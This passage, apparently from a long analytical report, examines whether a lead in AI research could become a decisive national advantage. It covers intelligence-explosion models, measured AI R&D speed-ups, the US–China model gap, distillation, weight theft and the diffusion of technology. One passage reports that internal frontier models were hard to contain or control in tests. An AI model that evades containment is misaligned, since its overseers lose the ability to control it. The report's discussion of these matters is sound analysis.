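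Economists calculate r by dividing λ by β. The parameter λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes the model as an equation in which software efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential when that exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1, because both require λ to be larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and r is 1.2.

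Nobody has a good measurement of r for AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that slows down and progress that accelerates. They thought it about 60 percent likely that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would compress more than ten.

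AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes loops in which AI designs better chips and helps industry produce more of them. These loops are much slower than the software loop. By Ord's rough figures, a round of improvement takes months for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) but decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. A country six months ahead might complete the software loop several times before its rival catches up, but it could not build a new generation of chip factories in that time. The argument that a short lead could become a large gap therefore depends almost entirely on software, which is also much easier to steal than a factory. The hardware loops would matter more for a lead of several years.

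### From a lead to a gap

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much computation as the leader to reach the same performance, because the square root of six is about 2.4. It could make up the difference by using about 2.4 times as many chips.

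Now suppose the leader automates its research and speeds it up tenfold for six months, while the follower's continues at the normal pace. The leader makes five years of progress. The follower makes half a year's, which brings it to where the leader stood when the speed-up began. The leader is now five years ahead, a gap of 6^5, or 7,776 times. With the chips the follower needs to run 10,000 AI researchers, the leader could run about 78 million equally good ones, and no rival could make up for that by buying more chips.

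The 78 million would be more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent. Ord calls this kind of growth an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the leader could also use research to make its models more intelligent.

A common guess is that AI will speed up technological progress tenfold. Rendall and colleagues quote Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Both forecasts are about technology in general. Progress in AI software might speed up more because it requires fewer factories and field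 trials.

The figure of 7,776 assumes a constant speed-up, enough computing power for all the experiments, and a follower who does not accelerate. The table drops these assumptions one at a time. Every row starts from a six-month lead and shows the gap six months later.

| What happens during the six months | Gap, in years of ordinary progress | Gap in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 0.5 | 2.4 times |
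| Leader runs 10 times faster | 5 | 7,776 times |
| Leader's speed-up climbs evenly from 1 to 10 | 2.75 | 138 times |
| Leader speeds up only half of its work tenfold; the other half is waiting for experiments | 0.9 | 5 times |
| Leader runs 10 times faster, follower 5 times | 3 | 216 times |
| Both run 10 times faster | 0.5 | 2.4 times |

A constant speed-up is unrealistic because AI would take over research gradually. If the speed-up rose evenly to ten, the gap would be 138 instead of 7,776. The speed-up would then keep rising if r were above 1, so assuming a constant tenfold speed-up could also be too low. It would shrink again if r were below 1.

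The compute assumption can reduce the gap even more. Researchers test ideas by training models, and hiring more researchers does not make the chips run faster. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinkers could only double its speed. This bottleneck would probably ease somewhat, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and better researchers waste fewer experiments. But some ideas work only in large models, so laboratories would still need some experiments that use a lot of compute.

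The follower can also speed up by automating its own research, paying for access to the leader's models, or stealing them. Bostrom calls the point after which an AI system's improvement comes mainly from its own work "crossover". Grace points out in her notes on his book that most of the improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly. A follower that starts six months behind and uses similar tools would probably be accelerating by the time the leader was running ten times faster. The row in which the follower runs five times faster is therefore a better guide than the one in which it stands still, but even its gap of 216 is very large.

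A large gap may not last long. If the follower gets the same tenfold speed-up six months after the leader, the gap stays at 7,776 while both keep improving, and the lead is still only six months. If software reaches a limit, the gap closes. Suppose only a further hundredfold improvement is possible. The leader reaches that limit in about three months, and the follower reaches it six months later. The leader then has an advantage of a hundredfold or more for about three months, and loses it over the next three. That would be too brief to help a state much if it needs two years to build drones and interceptors, but it might be enough for a state that could win with a cyberattack.

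### Takeoff length and the continuity objection

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lead time between competing projects. In the historical examples that Grace summarises, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the takeoff takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it together. If it takes several months to a few years, the projects' takeoffs may or may not overlap. Bostrom adds that the second project might start its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far behind when the first finishes, because the leader improves fastest near the end of its takeoff.

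Christiano doubts that a small group could outcompete the world, but in a comment on Grace's notes he agrees that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Kokotajlo disagrees. He thinks a leader can also win during a takeoff of several years, as long as its lead becomes equivalent to about thirty years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. That standard is demanding, because a six-month lead is worth only five years when research runs ten times faster. Reaching thirty years would require either research running sixty times faster or a three-year lead at the tenfold speed. Military technology as a whole would also have to speed up this much, since faster progress in AI software alone would not produce thirty years' worth of ships and missiles.

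Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that if AI capabilities improve step by step, the leader will never face a rival that is far behind, because its rivals will have improved as well. AI at some level N might be able to dominate a country whose AI is at level N−15, but not one whose AI is at N−1. People who imagine superintelligence defeating today's armed forces overlook that, by the time one state has superintelligence, the others will be defending themselves with the systems that came just before it.

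The objection is right if rivals stay one level behind, but continuous progress does not guarantee that they will, because it can be so fast that a six-month lead covers many levels. If one level is a doubling of software efficiency, then at the ordinary rate of sixfold a year a six-month lead is 1.3 levels, close to N against N−1. If the leader's research runs ten times faster while the follower's stays at the ordinary rate, the same lead is almost 13 levels, close to N against N−15. Proponents of racing and their critics could therefore agree on how large a gap is decisive but disagree on how fast the leader will progress.

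Nobody knows how many doublings it takes to dominate an opponent, and the number may depend on the kind of conflict. One doubling could be enough in cyberattack if it let the attacker find a class of flaws that the defender's AI could not. Thirteen might be too few against an opponent whose missiles are hidden and whose launch crews do not depend on computers.

### Reasons to expect the loop to slow down

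Rendall and colleagues call *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources run out, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power and algorithms behind it.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled more than twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so r was about 5, far above the threshold. For productivity in the American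 economy as a whole, their figures imply an r of only about a third. Thorstad is therefore right that research gets harder, but whether progress would fade depends on how much harder it gets in the particular field.

His claim that intelligence grows slowly is difficult to test because it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly steadily with exponentially more computing power, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. To assess a race between states, we need to know which contests the better system wins and by how much, and we can't learn this from chess ratings or measures of efficiency.

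Ord expects a limit because every round of the loop takes time. Standard models treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If generation time stays above some minimum, AI can improve at an accelerating rate, but its capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much it gains in each round. A mathematical singularity would require generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this very unlikely, since a training run or an experiment always takes some minimum time.

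He suggests a more plausible path. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter, then settles into a much faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as the system approaches a limit, which could come from the available training data, the design of neural networks or the chips.

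This path still allows large gaps. A laboratory six months behind is one and a half generations behind if a round takes four months, but six generations behind if rounds shrink to one month. Ord himself says that rapid self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all contest more likely. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. His argument rules out the most extreme version of the racing case, in which any lead becomes infinite, but it does not rule out the version with a factor of 7,776.

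Ord also warns against assuming that gains in efficiency carry over to every task. Much recent progress comes from training models on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might not improve as much on tasks where nobody can score the result quickly. Military strategy, diplomacy and judging an enemy's intentions are mostly of this kind, so a leader with an enormous advantage in writing software might have a much smaller one in deciding how to use it against a rival.

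### Measured speed-ups of AI research

The best current evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which supplied the estimate behind the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, read internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The study used an internal index that combines the results of many tests. The index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since, 1.9 times as fast, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account.

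The AI Futures Project used this to estimate AI's own contribution. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow when employees work faster. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

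A six-month lead produces a much smaller gap with a 1.7-fold speed-up than with a tenfold one. If the leader's research runs 1.7 times faster and the follower's does not speed up, the gap after six months is a factor of 4.6, or about two levels on the scale used above. At the measured pace, a lead of months does not yet produce a gap as large as the argument for racing requires. The argument depends on further acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues expect soon. When they keep only the runs of their forecasting model that match the current speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

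METR's estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. With 1.4 and the same 80 percent share, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. METR acknowledges that the 80 percent is also a guess. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to 新智元, this included the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about the less tidy abilities that Ord has in mind.

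Anthropic's own figures are broadly consistent with METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August the company publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. In a fuller, unpublished version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate slightly below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and gave its employee survey little weight because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity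 accurately.

METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away. That is possible, but Ord's analysis gives reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Small differences in returns can determine whether progress explodes or fades, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them. Rising growth rates are some evidence for an explosion, but returns could still fall later. The forecasters' record is also some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that figure to about 75 percent. By November they thought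 the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. This supports the assumption that a laboratory can pull ahead through better ideas without a matching increase in chips. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test those ideas. A leader short of chips could therefore have brilliant automated researchers that have to wait to run their experiments.

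METR studied only Anthropic, and other companies may be gaining less or more from automated research. If a rival stayed at the old pace while Anthropic's research ran 1.7 times faster, the gap would widen by a factor of about 1.9 every six months. How long this lasted would depend on how soon the rival automated its own research or copied Anthropic's methods.

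## Whether rivals could catch up by copying, theft or their own research

A country that is behind in AI can imitate the leader's products, steal its secrets, or do its own research knowing roughly what works, without repeating everything the leader did. Fast following means catching up soon and cheaply in any of these ways. This possibility is a serious objection to the second premise, because a lead that rivals can close within months is decisive only if the leader uses it in that time.

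The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites recent market history as evidence that rivals can catch up. In 2025 the most popular model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month. Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the best American models at about a tenth of the price. Small models from Alibaba's Qwen family now run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. But companies chose to release all of these models, and a company or government that thought its AI could bring a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep it private.

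### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag, it compares when Chinese and American models reached the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The lag fluctuates because companies release new models only every few months. In July 2025 a Qwen model scored about 145, just above Google's best model from March, so the lag was four months. The main models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December also scored about 145, below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April, so by December the lag had grown to about eight months. Each score is also uncertain by about three points either way, which equals two to three months of progress at the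 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after late 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy for the national gap. The lag had shrunk from eight months mostly because the frontier was moving faster. The gap in points had hardly changed since December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Chinese models by about 9.

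Other estimates from 2026 disagree, partly because they use different methods. *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, discusses a May evaluation of DeepSeek by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, revised its view in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives a newer figure. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) considers the future effect of new American restrictions.

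| Source | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, according to the Hacker News thread | May 2026 | About 8 months, growing |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9 |
| Center for a New American Security | 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months in future |

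China can trail by a small percentage and still be months behind. On Epoch's index, its 9-point deficit against a score of 154 was less than 6 percent but represented more than half a year of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the distance between the top models has closed "almost completely", and Business Today (2026) cites the report's figure of 2.7 percent for March. Those findings are compatible with a lag of several months.

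CAISI may estimate a longer lag because it uses private test questions. One commenter in the Hacker News thread infers that DeepSeek tuned its model to public benchmarks and that the model does worse on problems it has not seen. The commenter also offers a less charitable reading, that the US government finds American models win on tests only the government can run. Kimi K3's performance is harder to dismiss. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it also tied Sol in Arena's ranking of text models.

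All these figures describe models that outsiders can use. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. One participant in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that only the best internal model matters in a race to self-improving AI. If an American company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese company releases its model as soon as training ends, then a four-month gap between their public models means a ten-month gap between their best models. Chinese companies may also have stronger private models, but Z.ai hoped to finish training its next flagship and release it before the end of the year, which leaves little time to hold it back.

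An internal lead is worth less if the owner can't rely on the model. Axios reported that these systems had been hard to contain or control in tests, so the companies may not be able to use them fully, even for their own research.

### Independent research and the chips it needs

The leader can do little to stop a rival from doing its own research, and its success even helps the rival by proving that a method exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing how it had trained them. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months later, and on Epoch's index it beat o1-mini, one of OpenAI's two September models. A rival that catches up through its own research understands its system and can improve it without outside help, but one that steals a system may not.

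China has enough skilled researchers to catch up. Even Anthropic, which argues for tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, calls their talent world-class. Their main shortage is chips. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also say that computing power is a main constraint.

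Chinese companies have partly escaped the controls by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting was legal, because US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

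On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department closed much of this route by requiring Chinese companies to get a licence before using more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing power in a foreign data centre. Existing operators have 90 days to apply (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than five months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which by Epoch's estimate took 4.2 × 10^24 operations in 2025. They would need about seven years to train OpenAI's GPT-5, for which Epoch's speculative figure is 6.6 × 10^25. Companies without a licence can still use foreign data centres for research and for serving customers, but hardly for training frontier models.

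Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It had been releasing a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more without foreign compute. That would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Moonshot is already renting more chips in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese ones. These early reports come from unnamed sources and concern delays that have not happened yet, but they suggest export controls can lengthen a lead by months.

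Beijing's aims also affect how quickly it would follow. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says Chinese policymakers mainly want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services, and are not pursuing AGI. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* similarly denies that AGI drives Party policy or private investment. If this is right, China is not trying as hard to catch up as it could, and it might try much harder after an American breakthrough. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner warn that China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States if the Party came to see AI as a threat to its rule (Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*).

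### Published methods and open-weight models

Published research gives a follower methods, and open weights give it a finished model that it can run, study and train further. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained in *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. A follower that uses open weights saves the cost of the original training run, though it still needs chips to run the model. It doesn't get the training data or the unpublished techniques, and it must wait for the next version or make one itself.

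A leader can close this route by publishing less, though outsiders then no longer find its mistakes or extend its work. The leading American laboratories already keep most of their important methods secret. By 2026 this route mostly gave other countries access to Chinese models, although Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models to themselves. An open model that trails by four months can't put its users ahead, but it limits how far behind they fall. A country with no frontier laboratory could therefore be less than a year behind the frontier, as long as someone keeps publishing.

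### Distillation

With distillation, a follower can copy some of a model's skills without access to its code or weights. It sends the stronger model questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to see how developers do this, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

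The student does not acquire all the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs plenty of compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Outsiders also can't distil models that their owners keep internal, and these are the models most likely to matter for a decisive advantage.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. That month Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that appeared to come from distillation campaigns. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own architectural improvements instead.

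A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies' recent attempts to block distillation provide a rough test of how much it matters. Reuters' sources partly blame increasingly effective defences for the delay to GLM-5.5, the flagship model that Z.ai had planned for November, which suggests that distillation was making a real difference. But the chip rule took effect in the same month, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the defences. If GLM-5.5 arrives a few months late and about as good as planned, distillation was helpful but not essential.

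A leader can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of questions and hiding its model's reasoning. But one company can't stop distillation alone, because a rival it blocks can use another company's models. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot switched to other American companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

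How much distillation contributes also affects what would happen if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. An American slowdown would also slow the derived part, because there would be fewer new advances to copy. The more China depends on copying, the less likely it is to overtake an American industry that pauses. This makes it hard to maintain both that China is close only because it copies and that it would race ahead if America stopped, though the two claims are often made together.

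### Stolen algorithms and stolen weights

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that America's lead in algorithms might within a few years give it the same advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance sixfold a year, stealing a tenfold advantage would save a rival about 15 months, and stealing a hundredfold advantage would save about two and a half years. The most valuable ideas may fit into a few pages or one engineer's memory, so a rival could get them by hacking, bribery or recruitment.

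Soviet atomic espionage shows that a stolen design can save a rival time, but the rival still needs the means to use it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved a year or two. But the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, which took most of their time. For AI, the equivalent of plutonium is computing power. Someone who steals an algorithm still needs computing power to train a model with it, and people who can make it work on different chips.

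Stolen weights are the finished model, so a thief can skip training and start using it the same day. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on one ordinary hard drive at one byte each. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow, train them further and use them for AI research. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals an automated AI researcher and starts its own intelligence explosion, perhaps moving faster because it takes fewer precautions.

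In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

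In a contest for world domination, stealing the weights would be a top priority for the best intelligence agencies, so only level 5 security would be enough to protect them. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years and government help. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections at roughly level 3, which are meant to stop most criminal and corporate attackers but explicitly exclude state programmes that target it specifically. Laboratories have tightened their security since, and some of their improvements are secret, but no public evidence shows that any has reached level 5.

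eSecurity Planet reported on an intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that no model weights or source code were exposed and that Cathedral overstated the risk. The episode is more worrying for algorithms than for weights, because employees discuss research ideas in ordinary messages. It doesn't show that weights are easy to steal, since companies can isolate the machines that hold them. Anthropic could limit how much data leaves those machines without much harm to its research, but stopping researchers from talking to each other would slow it down.

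### Whether a compute lead survives theft

A rival that steals the leader's model draws level only at the moment of the theft. Suppose the leader has 11 times as much compute and can run 110,000 automated researchers, while the rival can run 10,000. Because researchers' work overlaps, 11 times as many make progress only about four times as fast, using the λ of 0.6 from the earlier example. If the leader's research then runs at ten times the ordinary pace, the rival's runs at about 2.4 times. After six months the leader is almost four years of ordinary progress ahead, and its software is roughly 900 times as efficient as the rival's.

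By this calculation, the leader could survive one theft, but a spy who can copy the model once can probably do it again, and a second theft six months later would wipe out the new gap. The compute advantage may also be smaller in practice. If four American companies share the country's chips equally while China pools all its own in one project, each company has less than three times as much compute as the Chinese project, rather than 11 times, and its research runs less than twice as fast.

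The Institute for Law & AI stresses that anyone can copy a model without cost. If the leader shared its best model, the laggard would catch up immediately, and on this view neither would gain a decisive military advantage. This conclusion holds only if both sides also have enough chips to run the model. If one country had 11 times as much compute as the other, sharing would give both equally clever AI workers, but the country with more compute would have 11 times as many.

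Brundage and Werner doubt that a compute advantage can keep China far behind. They argue that powerful AI requires scale and skill. China already has the skill, and the United States cannot indefinitely keep it from acquiring more compute. Export controls have slowed China, but they have also pushed companies such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently. Compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much gives far less than ten times the performance. They conclude that a world with several AI powers is inevitable, even if China's systems remain somewhat worse.

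The best-known study of these returns, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05. Eleven times as much compute would lower the error by only about 11 percent, but small reductions in error have brought large improvements in what models can do. At a sixfold improvement a year, an elevenfold compute advantage equals about 16 months of algorithmic progress, near the middle of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure. A leader could therefore hold a long lead despite diminishing returns, provided it keeps its advantage in chips.

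Anthropic adds that a lead can widen over time, because a company with more chips can run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, which generally favours cooperation, concedes that a bigger lead may bring ever larger military or economic gains. If AI-run research also accelerates, the leader could pull further ahead of a follower whose progress is steady. Brundage and Werner give good reasons to think that China will eventually have very powerful AI. But the leader could still gain a decisive advantage if China gets it too late, and they don't say how late that would be. Their argument does count strongly against plans that depend on staying ahead for many years.

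Compute also affects the supposed trade-off between safety and speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate excludes a long pause, but on these figures a government that wants to keep its lead should worry much more about smuggled chips and stolen weights than about safety tests.

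### Theft in Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument requires theft to be easy at first and nearly impossible later. In 2024 he called it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories, which is a large part of why he saw China as a dangerous competitor despite its weaker models. But a two-year lead can bring "complete dominance" only if China can't catch up by theft during those two years. He recognizes this and proposes locking down the laboratories very soon. The two claims are consistent, but the second depends on a level of security that RAND thought no company could yet provide.

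As long as Chinese spies can take whatever American laboratories discover, faster American research also speeds up China's, and neither country gains much of a lead. A government that accepted Aschenbrenner's account of theft should therefore secure the laboratories before it tries to accelerate them, even if the precautions slow research. A late lockdown would also leave China with everything it had already taken. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that researchers were developing the key breakthroughs for AGI "right now", so on his account some of the most important secrets may already have been stolen.

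Yet American models have stayed months ahead. Either Chinese spies have taken less than he feared, or they have taken a great deal and China has lacked the chips to benefit from it. He expected chips to be a smaller obstacle, arguing that China's 7-nanometre manufacturing was good enough, that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse for their price than Nvidia's, and that China could add more electricity generation than the United States. Huawei's small output suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be to make such chips in large numbers. If a shortage of chips explains the American lead, that lead could survive some theft, but only until China could make or obtain enough chips.

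## Whether AI capability would turn into economic and military power in time

Even if a country keeps its lead in AI and nobody steals its models, it becomes more powerful only as its firms and armed forces put them to use. The spread of a technology into wide use, which economists call diffusion, has usually taken decades, so a rival one year behind in AI could catch up long before the leader's economy and armed forces had changed much.

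### The second industrial revolution

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the fullest version of this objection in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). On the usual account, a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting monopoly profits while those industries are young. Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses in nearly every industry, and bring their full benefits only after other machines and working methods change to suit them. In his theory, a country that trains many ordinary engineers therefore gains more than a country with a few brilliant laboratories.

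Ding's main case is the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the most advanced science-based industry, chemicals, and by 1913 it made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. He also credits technical colleges that trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.

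In an interview published by Stanford HAI, Ding describes how British ironmakers learned to produce cheap wrought iron in the late 1700s. Iron goods never made up a large share of British exports or brought in great monopoly profits. The process contributed most to growth only after about 1815, as iron machines spread through the economy. Britain had done much of the pioneering work on machine tools, but American manufacturers then developed them further. Ding sees a similar pattern in the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics but American firms adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

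Three cases are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron. The theory is about which country leads over several decades, so it doesn't predict who would win a war in a given year. American experience in the First World War suggests that even an established industrial lead takes time to become military power. In 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's manufactured goods. But when it entered the war in 1917, it needed about a year to send a large army to France, and that army fought mostly with French artillery and aircraft.

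### Electricity in armed forces

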